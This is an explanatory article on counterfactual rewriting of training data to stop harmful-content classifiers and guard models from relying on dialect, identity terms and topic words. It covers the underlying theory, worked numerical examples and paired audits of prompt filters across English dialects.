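# Counterfactual rewriting to remove dialect and topic cues from harmful-content classifiers

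## How harmful-content classifiers come to rely on dialect, identity terms and topic words

A harmful-content classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or not. Harm can mean hate speech, insults, threats or requests for help with a crime, depending on what the developer wants to catch. These classifiers often react to features of the wording that have no bearing on harm, such as the name of a social group, a dialect, or a word like "bomb". Counterfactual rewriting is one proposed remedy. Developers copy a training text, change one chosen feature, keep the rest as close to the original as possible, and train on both versions so that the feature stops predicting the label. How well this can work depends a good deal on how the classifier came to rely on that feature.

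A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from the discussion pages of Wikipedia articles, which human raters had marked as toxic or not. Training adjusts the model until its output agrees with the raters as often as possible. The simple model in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) gives a weight to every word and short phrase, adds up the weights of those that occur in a text, and turns the sum into a probability. A word that appears mostly in texts labelled abusive gets a weight that raises the score. Neural networks also take account of context, but training fits them, too, to whatever separates the labels in the sample.

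Harmful-content classifiers can learn to rely on features that shouldn't matter. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, point out that standard statistical learning has no concept that separates legitimate predictors from spurious ones. Borrowing from causal reasoning, they call a feature spurious if changing it would leave the correct label the same. A surface cue is a feature of wording (a dialect, an identity term, a topic word, a style) that correlates with the harmful label without making a text harmful.

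Developers use harmful-content classifiers in two settings. In the first, online platforms and forums run them on people's posts, either to remove posts that score above a threshold or to decide which ones human moderators see first. The same flaw can cause different problems depending on which use a site chooses. Dixon and colleagues imagine a classifier that gives a high score to any comment containing the word "gay". If a site deletes high-scoring comments, the subject becomes hard to discuss there. If the site reviews high-scoring comments first and publishes them as moderators approve them, those comments may appear sooner than everyone else's. In the second setting, a classifier called a guard model screens the prompts that users send to a large language model, or the model's responses.

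Both settings produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. For example, a guard model that relies on violent vocabulary may block a prompt about how to "kill" a computer process (*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, 2026). A false negative is a harmful text that the classifier misses, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. A classifier might miss the tweet "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman", which Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) quote as implicit abuse in *Detection of Abusive Language*, because it contains no abusive word.

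Error counts depend on which texts are labeled harmless, and those labels can be disputed. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a recent guard model, reports that a notable portion of the model's false positives are prompts that arguably deserved a flag, such as requests about covert poisoning that the benchmark had marked safe. Others are real mistakes in which the model treats the mention of a sensitive subject as an endorsement of harm.

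### Cues that come from the sample

The more familiar way for a classifier to pick up a surface cue is from the mix of texts in the sample. Even if every label is correct, a harmless word can occur mostly in harmful texts.

Dixon and colleagues found this with identity terms. Early versions of their toxicity classifier gave unreasonably high scores to statements like "I am a gay man". In the training data the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their held-out sample were toxic, and if that share holds for the training data, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a comment containing the word was toxic:

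P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

More than half of the training comments that contained "gay" were toxic, compared with a tenth of all comments. A model that gives higher toxicity scores to comments containing the word is therefore predicting its training data correctly. Among other group names, "queer" was five times as frequent in toxic comments as overall, while "black" was only slightly more frequent and "heterosexual" slightly less.

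To correct this, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms, enough to make the proportion of toxic examples for each term match the rest of the data. They matched the passages by length because toxic comments tend to be short. On a synthetic test of template sentences filled with different group names, the gaps between the false-positive rates for individual terms and the overall rate shrank by more than a quarter. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help, and performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Counterfactual rewriting alters examples instead of adding existing text, but it relies on the same principle that a cue balanced across toxic and harmless examples no longer helps predict the label.

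Classifiers come to rely on topic words in the same way, usually because of how dataset builders searched for abuse. Abuse is rare (between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, by one estimate that Wiegand and colleagues cite), so builders look for it with keywords or on topics that attract it instead of sampling at random. One widely used Twitter dataset, which Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016, drew many of its sexist tweets from arguments about women as football commentators, so the words most strongly associated with abuse in it include "commentator", "football" and "sport". Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5% were.

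A single account had also written 99% of the racist tweets in the same dataset. A classifier can do well on such data by learning that one person's writing habits. Wiegand and colleagues therefore recommend testing classifiers on data from a different source than the training data, which is called an out-of-domain test. The classifier trained on the football-heavy dataset had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 80.5 on held-out tweets from that dataset, and between 53 and 62 on five other datasets.

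Guard models can learn such cues from a single gap in their training data. In one experiment in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), the only indirectly worded requests in the training data were harmful ones. The resulting guard flagged 16% of harmless requests when they were worded indirectly, but under 1% of the same requests in their original wording. When the training data also included harmless indirect rewrites, the 16% fell to 1.1%.

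### Cues that come from the labels

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists possible sources of such bias, including how items are sampled, the make-up of the online population and the labellers' own biases. Biased labelling is a different kind of problem because the training data then contain harmless texts labelled as harmful, and a classifier that learns to flag similar texts reproduces a human error.

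The best-documented case concerns African American English (AAE), a rule-governed dialect common among, but not limited to, African Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two large Twitter datasets labelled by crowdworkers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a statistical model built from geolocated tweets and census data. The probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in one dataset (r = 0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the other (r = 0.35).

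Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the association. On the first dataset, the classifier flagged 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% for tweets in white-aligned English (the reference variety, which other authors call Standard American English, or SAE). Its overall accuracy was nevertheless higher on AAE tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is only possible if at least 87% of the AAE tweets in the test data were labeled offensive. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the classifier served AAE speakers better.

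These correlations don't by themselves show that the labels were wrong, since the tweets in the sample might really have been more offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, scoring "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Some workers saw only the tweet, others also saw its likely dialect, and a third group was prompted to consider the author's likely race. The average score for AAE tweets fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either the dialect information or the race prompt. Only the race prompt made a significant difference to whether workers said the tweets offended them personally, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

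The text hadn't changed, so at least some of the original ratings reflected what the annotators did not know about the speaker. The size of this effect is harder to judge because three quarters of the workers were white and, as Sap and colleagues concede, a wish not to seem prejudiced may have affected the answers. If the original labels are too harsh on AAE, the 46.3% probably understates the problem, because it leaves out every harmless AAE tweet that the annotators had already mislabelled.

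At about the same time, Davidson and colleagues found the same problem across five Twitter datasets. They trained a classifier on each dataset and tested all five on tweets by users whose language aligned strongly with that of either black or white Americans. In almost every comparison, the classifiers flagged the black-aligned tweets more often. For example, the classifier trained on Davidson's earlier dataset labeled 17% of black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of white-aligned ones. The gaps mostly remained, but were usually smaller, when the researchers compared only tweets containing the same sensitive keyword. They had no reliable labels for the test tweets, so they could not rule out that some of the gap reflected real differences in content.

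Their explanation involves both labels and sampling, which can together make dialect a cue in real data. Annotators bring their own biases, and recruiting activists as annotators did not obviously help, since a classifier trained on their labels still flagged black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often. The sampling was also skewed. Davidson's earlier dataset was collected by searching for terms from a crowdsourced lexicon of hate speech, and some of those terms are common in AAE, so the search returned a disproportionate number of AAE tweets.

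The difference between a lopsided sample and wrong labels matters for rewriting because a rewrite normally inherits the label of its original. If the labels are right and the sample is lopsided, developers can turn a harmless sentence about one group into a harmless sentence about another and keep the label, as they intend. But if an annotator has wrongly marked a harmless AAE tweet as offensive, an SAE copy with the same label teaches the classifier that the SAE version is offensive too. This may close the gap between dialects, but only by spreading the error. A few researchers have instead used rewriting to find and correct the wrong labels.

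Newer systems still have this problem. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems, three of them guard models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system was reliably worse than individual native speakers at telling hate without marked vocabulary from harmless text that resembles hate.

### Two ways to rewrite a text

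Suppose the training data contain the harmless sentence "My Muslim neighbour fixed my bike on Sunday". A developer who worries that the classifier treats "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity can add "My Methodist neighbour fixed my bike on Sunday", also labelled harmless. This is a label-preserving rewrite, which changes the surface cue but keeps the label because the meaning relevant to harm stays the same. Swapping one dialect for another works the same way. The developer would also rewrite harmful sentences, adding a copy aimed at Methodists for each insult aimed at Muslims, so that neither word helps predict the label.

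A label-flipping rewrite changes a text's label but keeps its topic and nearly all of its words. For example, changing "better" to "worse" in "Women commentators have made football coverage better" turns the sentence into a sexist generalisation. After training on many such pairs, a classifier can no longer rely on "football" or "commentator", because each occurs equally often under both labels. It has to use whatever differs between the two versions.

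The label-flipping method comes mainly from Kaushik and colleagues, who worked on film reviews rather than harmful content. They asked crowdworkers to edit each review to express the opposite opinion, while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. They did something similar with pairs of sentences in which one may or may not follow from the other. In the original reviews, a film's genre helped to predict whether the reviewer liked it. A small neural network trained on those reviews classified 79.3% of unedited test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of edited ones. When it was trained on both kinds, it scored 81.7% and 92.0%, and genre lost its predictive value. BERT, a larger pretrained model, lost less accuracy on the edited reviews even when trained only on the originals. Developers have since applied the idea to guard models. For each category of harmful request, *HaloGuard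 1.0* (2026) builds a harmless counterpart with the same topic and sensitive vocabulary but a different intent.

The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something irrelevant to the label and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label and checks that the prediction reverses too. A classifier needs to pass both, because one that called every text harmless would pass every invariance test.

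### What would count as success

Most of this literature defines fairness between groups as some version of equal error rates. Dixon and colleagues apply this to identity terms. If FPR is the false-positive rate over the whole test set and FPR_t is the rate on texts containing the term t, an unbiased classifier has FPR_t = FPR for every t, and likewise for false negatives. They measure deviation from equality by summing |FPR − FPR_t| over all terms. This sum does not reflect how high the common rate is, so a classifier can reach equality by getting worse for everyone. Both error rates matter because, as Sabadin and colleagues observe, lowering a classifier's sensitivity to spare the speakers of a dialect also weakens their protection against abuse.

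A robust classifier should give the same verdict when a text is paraphrased without changing its meaning. Researchers can measure this with the label flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one paraphrase reverses the verdict. The rate depends on the number and quality of the paraphrases, because each additional paraphrase is another chance for a reversal, and a careless one may change the meaning.

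A classifier can also do well on both counts because the rewriting has replaced the old cue with a new one. If the editors of the football sentences always used "worse", the word would become a sign of sexism. Feder and colleagues raise a similar case, in which annotators who have to rewrite examples without negation may find some other shortcut. Such a pattern is an artifact, meaning that it comes from how the dataset was made and predicts the label only there. A test set made by the same editors or the same language model would also contain the artifact, so a classifier that relied on it would still score well. Researchers have to test on data from another source or examine the rewrites themselves to detect it.

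## What rewriting can remove in theory

Counterfactual rewriting aims to make a classifier indifferent to a surface cue. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this aim an exact form. Let X be a text, Z the cue, and X(z) the text as it would have read if the cue had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

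f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

apart from texts that occur with probability zero. In words, the score stays the same when only the cue changes. A sentiment classifier that scores "tasty Mexican food" differently from "tasty Indian food" fails the condition.

The condition concerns pairs of texts, but ordinary data contain only one member of each pair. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive the pattern an invariant classifier's scores must show in ordinary data, which depends on how the labels arose. If the label shapes the text, as when a hostile author sets out to write a hostile comment, texts with the same label must have the same distribution of scores with and without the cue. For yes-or-no verdicts, this means equal false-positive and false-negative rates, the standard that Dixon and colleagues apply to identity terms. If the text instead determines the label, as when annotators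 judge what they read, and a hidden common cause links the cue to the label, the distribution of scores must be the same with and without the cue across all texts, regardless of label. Moderation data fit both descriptions to some extent. The choice matters because, on product reviews, a training penalty built for the wrong description made a classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

Meeting either standard doesn't establish invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that no such statistical independence puts any bound on how often the verdict would stay the same if the cue changed. One construction in the paper amounts to a classifier that flags half of the texts with the cue and half of those without it, yet would reverse its verdict on every text if the cue changed. Rewriting avoids this problem because it supplies a version of each text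 with the cue changed.

They also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an exactly invariant classifier can use only inputs that the cue doesn't influence. If the cue influences every input, the classifier must give every text the same score. Dialect is much closer to this case than an identity term is, because it can alter spelling, grammar and vocabulary throughout a comment, while an identity term may affect only one word. The result doesn't rule out approximate invariance.

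Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain causal assumptions, the invariant classifier that is most accurate on the training data is also the most accurate invariant classifier on new data in which the link between cue and label has changed. The result requires the new data to have the same overall share of each label as the training data. This is often not the case in moderation, because abuse is much rarer among ordinary posts than in many training sets.

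Invariance is also the wrong goal when the label depends on the cue. "Women belong in the kitchen" is sexist and "Chefs belong in the kitchen" isn't, so replacing "women" with "chefs" and keeping the label produces a mislabelled copy. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that, among spurious features in language tasks, those that affect the label are more common.

### A worked example with 1,000 comments

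Suppose a training set has 1,000 comments. A cue appears in 200 of them, and 160 of those are harmful. Of the 800 without the cue, 160 are harmful. The harmful share is 0.8 with the cue and 0.2 without it. The table shows how three kinds of rewriting change these shares when the developer trains on both the originals and the copies.

| Training set | Harmful share with the cue | Harmful share without the cue |
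|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 160 of 200 = 0.80 | 160 of 800 = 0.20 |
| Plus a copy of every comment with the cue toggled and the label kept | 320 of 1,000 = 0.32 | 320 of 1,000 = 0.32 |
| Plus a copy of every comment with the label flipped and the cue kept | 200 of 400 = 0.50 | 800 of 1,600 = 0.50 |
| Plus a harmless copy of each harmful comment, with the cue kept | 160 of 360 = 0.44 | 160 of 960 = 0.17 |

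Toggling means removing the cue from the 200 comments that have it and adding it to the 800 that don't. The comments with the cue are then 200 originals, 160 of them harmful, and 800 copies, 160 of them harmful. Both directions are necessary, because if the developer only removes the cue, the harmful share stays at 0.8 among comments with the cue and rises to 0.32 among those without it. Toggling equalises the shares and also makes every comment appear twice, identical except for the cue and with the same label, so the cue adds no information about the label beyond what is in the rest of the text. Dixon and colleagues' extra Wikipedia passages balanced the shares but created no such pairs.

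Flipping every label brings the share to one half on both sides, as it did for the topic words in the football sentences. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) applies this to real data. Its method finds the two-word phrases that best predict a label and has a language model rewrite texts containing them so that the label changes, which brings each phrase's label share to about 0.5.

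A share of one half does not guarantee invariance, because changing the feature can still change the correct label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows this with a small grammar for restaurant reviews. If reviewers write "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often, neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, but changing either one reverses it. A feature can also predict the label without affecting it. For example, praise for pizza can outnumber complaints in a dataset even though the choice of dish never determines the verdict. Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone can't identify which cues to remove, and that someone has to know which features should not matter.

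The method in the last row of the table doesn't require the developer to write new hate speech. It narrows the gap between the two shares from 0.6 to 0.28, but the cue remains a useful predictor because the harmless originals have no harmful partners and most of them lack the cue. Training only on the harmful comments and their harmless copies would bring both shares to 0.5, but it would discard 680 real harmless comments.

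All of this assumes that the rewrite changes the whole cue. Suppose a program toggles a list of AAE words, but 150 of the 200 comments also contain a grammatical marker of AAE, such as the habitual "be" in "she be working late", and 120 of those 150 are harmful. The program doesn't change the grammar, so the augmented set contains 300 texts with the marker, 240 of them harmful. The harmful share of these texts is still 0.8, compared with 400 of 1,700, or 0.24, for all other texts.

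The toggling makes the marker more useful to the classifier. In the originals, the marker added nothing to the word list, since comments with the listed words were harmful 80% of the time whether they had the marker (120 of 150) or not (40 of 50). After the toggling, the marker strongly predicts harm, while the listed words no longer predict it at all. A classifier trained on this set could ignore every listed word and still penalise AAE.

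### Edits that leave out a relevant feature

Label-flipping rewrites can also miss features, in this case ones that the classifier ought to use. Joshi and He (2021) analyze this for a linear classifier in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Their label y is +1 or −1, equally often. Relevant features, which they call robust, follow the label in every dataset, while the cue follows it in the training data but may not elsewhere.

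The smallest version that shows the effect has two relevant features, r₁ and r₂, and a cue s. In the training data each equals y plus its own random noise with variance 1. The classifier's score is w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃s, and least-squares fitting chooses the weights. The fitted weights satisfy one equation per feature, which requires that the average product of the feature with the score equal the average product of the feature with the label. Each feature's average square is 2 (1 from y and 1 from the noise), while the average product of two different features, or of a feature and the label, is 1. This gives

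2w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1
w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ = 1
w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃ = 1

and the solution is ¼ for each weight. The cue gets as much weight as the relevant features because nothing in the data tells them apart.

Now an editor flips the label of every text. In the model, the best edit moves each relevant feature to the average value of the opposite class, which means subtracting 2y, and leaves the cue alone. In the edited copy, r₁ and r₂ agree with the new label and s still agrees with the old one. Over originals and copies together, the product of s with the label averages +1 in one half and −1 in the other, which cancels. The products of s with r₁ and r₂ cancel in the same way. The equations become

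2w₁ + w₂ = 1
w₁ + 2w₂ = 1
2w₃ = 0

so the weights are ⅓, ⅓ and 0. A classifier that had never seen the cue would have the same weights. Joshi and He prove this for any number of features, and the editor never needs to touch the cue, or even know what it is.

If the editor changes only r₁, then r₂ behaves exactly as s does. It keeps its old value while the label reverses, so its products with the label and with r₁ cancel across each pair. The equations become 2w₁ = 1, 2w₂ + w₃ = 0 and w₂ + 2w₃ = 0, which give weights of ½, 0 and 0. The classifier no longer uses the cue, but it no longer uses r₂ either, which is a good feature. This could happen if an editor made every hateful comment harmless by deleting a slur, because a classifier trained on the resulting pairs would learn to look for slurs and to ignore threats that contain none.

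The cost depends on what the cue does in new data. For the three-feature version, the normal distribution gives these accuracies:

| Training data | Cue still follows the label | Cue unrelated to the label | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 96% | 88% | 72% |
| Plus edits to both relevant features | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Plus edits to one relevant feature | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Incomplete edits protect against a reversal in the cue's relationship with the label, but they do worse than no rewriting when the cue stops being informative. Joshi and He prove a general version of this for test data in which the cue is unrelated to the label. If the edited features carry a small enough part of the relevant signal, a classifier trained with the edits ends up further from the ideal one than a classifier trained only on the originals. They found a similar pattern in crowdworkers' edits.

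The earlier paper *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) uses a linear model to explain why a classifier would rely on a cue when it could use a relevant feature instead. If the relevant feature causes the label and the classifier observes it perfectly, a linear fit gives the cue no weight. If the relevant feature is observed with noise, the fit shifts weight to the cue. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in networks that learn imperfect representations from limited data.

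Kaushik and colleagues tested the idea by replacing words with noise. A classifier trained on film reviews was 79.9% accurate on Yelp reviews. Replacing the passages that people had marked as the reason for each label lowered its accuracy on Yelp by about 29 points. Replacing everything else raised it by 1.5 points, but lowered accuracy on film reviews by about 10. On sentence-pair tasks, replacing the unmarked text didn't help, but it did much less damage than replacing the marked passages. These results support the view that human editors find words that matter, but don't show that they find all of them. Kaushik and colleagues concede that a gap remains between their simplified model and real text.

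### When independent edits leave no bias

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) ask in *Competency Problems* how editing affects every word at once. Their strict standard is that no single word should predict the label, because a competent reader judges the whole text. In their model of human bias, a person draws texts from an unbiased pool and, whenever word i appears with label 0, discards the text with probability rᵢ. Among the remaining texts that contain the word, the share with label 1 is 1/(2 − rᵢ). The cue's share of 0.8 in the 1,000 comments corresponds to rᵢ = 0.75. Collecting more texts in the same way doesn't reduce this share.

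Next, editors change the texts and relabel them. Let eᵢ be the probability that the edit added or removed word i, and sᵢ the probability that it changed the label, both among edited texts that contain the word. Gardner and colleagues assume that words, edits and label changes are all independent of one another. Their formula for the share of label 1 among edited texts with the word can then be rearranged as

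½ + rᵢ(1 − eᵢ)(1 − 2sᵢ) / (2(2 − rᵢ))

The second term is the remaining bias. The paper's proposition is that this term disappears if and only if the data had no bias to begin with (rᵢ = 0), the edits always toggle the word (eᵢ = 1), or the edits change the label half the time (sᵢ = ½).

The proposition describes only the edited texts, but the right rate of label flipping depends on whether the developer also keeps the originals. Suppose editors leave the cue in place and flip every label, so that eᵢ = 0 and sᵢ = 1. By the formula, the share is 0.2 among the edited texts, compared with 0.8 among the originals, and 0.5 when the two sets are combined. If editors flip half the labels instead, the edited texts are balanced, but adding the originals raises the share to 0.65.

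Real edits seldom satisfy the conditions. Always toggling every word would mean inserting each word of the vocabulary into every text that lacks it, which Gardner and colleagues dismiss as impractical. Flipping half the labels is feasible, but the label change must also be independent of which words the editor touches, and human editors pick words because they change the label. If an editor makes hateful comments harmless by inserting "respect" and otherwise makes small edits that keep the label, "respect" will still predict harmlessness even if half the labels flip. Gardner and colleagues say that no human edits of language can realistically meet the assumptions, and they offer the result as guidance. They recommend flipping about half the labels, keeping the flips unrelated to the choice of words, and checking the edited data for new correlations.

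Their two case studies fit the formula reasonably well. In a set of edited yes-or-no questions, the median rate of label change per word was 0.43, and almost no word still detectably predicted the answer. Edited film reviews, where every edit changed the label, had about as many predictive words as the originals.

### How bad a rewrite can be

A developer can also balance the data by reweighting the training examples instead of writing new ones. The standard weight for a text with label y and cue value c is P(y)P(c)/P(y, c). In the 1,000 comments, a harmful comment with the cue gets 0.32 × 0.2 / 0.16 = 0.4, and a harmless one with the cue gets 0.68 × 0.2 / 0.04 = 3.4. The weighted harmful share is then 0.32 with and without the cue, just as it is after toggling. But the correction depends on 40 harmless comments that each count 3.4 times, and there would be even fewer of these comments if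 the link between cue and label were stronger.

Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, compare the two methods. They consider data in which the cue has no connection with the label, and bound a classifier's error there by the sum of four terms:

error on the augmented training data + √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + λ

N is the number of original texts and δ is the probability that the bound fails. D is the average distance between the rewrites and the texts that would have existed with a different cue, and λ is a further penalty that vanishes as the rewrites improve. The corresponding bound for reweighting has no D, but its sampling error grows as the link between cue and label gets stronger. More data therefore steadily improves reweighting, but it can't remove the error that bad rewrites introduce.

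To find out how imperfect rewrites can be and still help, they simulated rewrites that moved the cue only part of the way to its new value. With 600 training examples, rewrites that moved the cue about a fifth of the way beat reweighting even when cue and label were strongly linked. In a second simulation, they kept the link strong and increased the number of examples. Reweighting eventually overtook those rewrites, but not rewrites that moved the cue about three tenths of the way, which reached 84.9% accuracy with 1,999 examples, the best result in that simulation. A classifier that used only the relevant features would have reached 93.4%.

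Those thresholds look easy to meet, but they apply to a rewriter that makes the right kind of change, just too little of it. Feder and colleagues' test on real restaurant reviews shows that other errors matter more. They selected training reviews so that mentioning food correlated with the overall rating, then tested on data without that correlation. A classifier trained on the original reviews scored 64%, and reweighting raised this to 68%. GPT-4 rewrites raised it to 75% when the researchers guided them with reviews that had the same ratings but differed in whether they mentioned food. When GPT-4 instead rewrote reviews in the style of others picked at random, accuracy fell to 62%, lower than with no correction.

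### What real rewriters change

Each of these results depends on an assumption about the rewriter, either that it changes the whole cue, that it changes every relevant feature, or that it changes nothing else. Theory can't establish whether a crowdworker or a language model meets that assumption. Evidence on language models suggests that the last one is the hardest to satisfy. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked models to reverse one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, and leave the rest alone. The models often also changed tone, length or grammar, and GPT-4o corrected typos almost every time. If only the sentiment had changed, a second rewrite that changed it back should have restored the original scores from a reward model (a model that rates responses), but it didn't.

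Reber and colleagues correct for this by comparing a rewrite with the rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts show the rewriter's habits. They prove that the correction works if those habits don't depend on the direction of the change and if their effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect without interacting with it. They present the proof as showing that such a correction is possible, not that real rewriters meet either condition.

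A harmful-content classifier can learn the rewriter's habits, such as tidy spelling, as a new cue if the share of harmful comments differs between the copies and the originals. In the example of 1,000 comments, 32% of the originals are harmful. If the developer changes the original cue and keeps the labels, 32% of the copies are harmful too, so recognising the rewriter's style doesn't help. If the developer flips every label, 68% of the copies are harmful, and tidy spelling becomes a sign of harm. If the developer only makes harmless copies of harmful comments, every copy is harmless and tidy spelling becomes a sign of safety.

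*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which rewrites the training data of reward models, addresses a similar problem, that changing one relevant attribute may inadvertently change irrelevant ones. It adds pairs of texts labeled "tie" to teach the model to ignore the irrelevant attributes. A developer of harmful-content classifiers could likewise include rewrites by the same language model that leave the label unchanged.

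That remedy requires the original label to remain correct after the rewrite. Feder and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented hospital note about a 58-year-old man with pneumonia and a history of hypertension, which GPT-4 rewrote in another doctor's style. The new version describes him as "a middle-aged man" and doesn't mention hypertension, but a classifier meant to detect hypertension would still receive the note as a positive example.

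## Audits that rewrite a text and compare the classifier's scores

Researchers can also use rewrites to test a finished classifier. In a paired audit, they run the classifier on a text and its rewrite and compare the two scores. If the rewrite changes only the cue, any difference between the scores comes from the cue. Sap et al. and Davidson et al. tested classifiers on tweets without such pairs.

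### The steps of a paired audit

The researcher starts with reliably labeled harmful and harmless texts and rewrites one attribute of each. A program can swap group names or insert grammatical features of a dialect, and a language model can translate whole passages. The researcher then checks that each rewrite keeps the original meaning. If a translation turned a mild complaint into a threat, a different classification would be correct.

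Both versions then go through the classifier with the same settings. Suppose there are n pairs of harmless texts. In b of them the classifier flags only the rewrite, and in c of them it flags only the original. Then

change in false-positive rate = (b − c) / n

share of pairs with a changed verdict = (b + c) / n

The share of verdicts that change after rewriting can differ greatly from the change in the false-positive rate. If rewriting 1,000 harmless texts reverses 100 verdicts in each direction, a fifth of the verdicts change but the false-positive rate stays the same. Such a classifier is unstable, but it doesn't penalise the rewritten attribute on average.

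Finally, the researcher checks whether chance could explain the result, usually with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose verdict changed. If the attribute made no difference, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go in either direction, and (b − c)² / (b + c), where b and c count the changes in each direction, would exceed 10.8 in only about one in a thousand audits.

### Three prompt filters and five dialects

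Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, ran such an audit on filters that screen prompts for image generators. They took 2,216 harmful prompts from an existing benchmark and made 2,400 harmless ones by having GPT-5.4 expand captions of ordinary photographs. GPT-5.4 then translated all 4,616 prompts from SAE into AAE, Chicano English, colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect versions. The model refused to translate some harmful prompts, and Kim and colleagues kept only those it translated into all five dialects. Partly for this reason, the set has only 80 explicit pornography prompts, compared with nearly 200 in most other harmful categories.

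The study covered three text filters. NSFW-T is a small open-source neural network that estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe and flags the prompt if that probability is above 0.5. LatentGuard compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts and flags it if the similarity is high enough. The OpenAI Moderation API is a commercial service that scores text in several categories of harm. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each filter flagged.

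| Variety | NSFW-T, harmless | NSFW-T, harmful | LatentGuard, harmless | LatentGuard, harmful | OpenAI, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15.6 | 71.6 | 3.8 | 37.3 | 30.0 |
| AAE | 32.4 | 88.1 | 8.1 | 52.4 | 26.9 |
| Chicano English | 43.8 | 76.1 | 2.8 | 45.2 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean English | 21.3 | 74.1 | 8.6 | 41.9 | 28.5 |
| Indian English | 15.7 | 69.4 | 1.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican English | 8.0 | 73.2 | 6.5 | 41.7 | 25.4 |

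NSFW-T's false-positive rate doubled for AAE and nearly tripled for Chicano English. It flagged 374 of the 2,400 harmless prompts in SAE and 1,050 in Chicano English. The McNemar statistic for this difference is at least 321 (676²/1,424), the value it would have if the filter never flagged both versions of the same prompt. For one harmless prompt about a boy jumping on a skateboard, NSFW-T gave the SAE version a score of 0.05 and the AAE version, which mentions "a sick jump trick", a score of 0.92.

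The filter flagged about 16 percentage points more of both the harmless and the harmful prompts in AAE than in SAE, which is roughly what a lower threshold for AAE would do. In Chicano English, it flagged 28 points more of the harmless prompts but only 4.5 points more of the harmful ones, so it was much worse at telling them apart. It flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in SAE.

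LatentGuard's false-positive rate more than doubled for AAE and Singaporean English. This is a clearer problem than the over-flagging of harmful prompts in dialect that Kim and colleagues describe, since flagging a harmful prompt is correct.

The Moderation API erred in the other direction. It flagged at most 0.25% of the harmless prompts in any variety, but it caught 69 fewer harmful prompts in AAE than in SAE, a drop of about a tenth. Pairing the prompts makes an effect of this size easier to detect. McNemar's test on the pairs gives a p-value below 0.001, compared with about 0.02 if the two sets of prompts are treated as unrelated. The API also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in Standard German (24.1% against 31.9%) and fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic (25.2% against 27.7%).

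### Controls for unfamiliar text and for translation errors

A filter might react to any unusual text, whether or not it is in a dialect. To test this, Kim and colleagues made misspelled copies of the SAE prompts by substituting, deleting and swapping random letters. A search procedure adjusted the number of typos until the misspelled copy was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured this distance with CLIP, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that similar texts get similar lists. They repeated the process with five sets of random typos and subtracted the average effect of the typos from the effect of the dialect.

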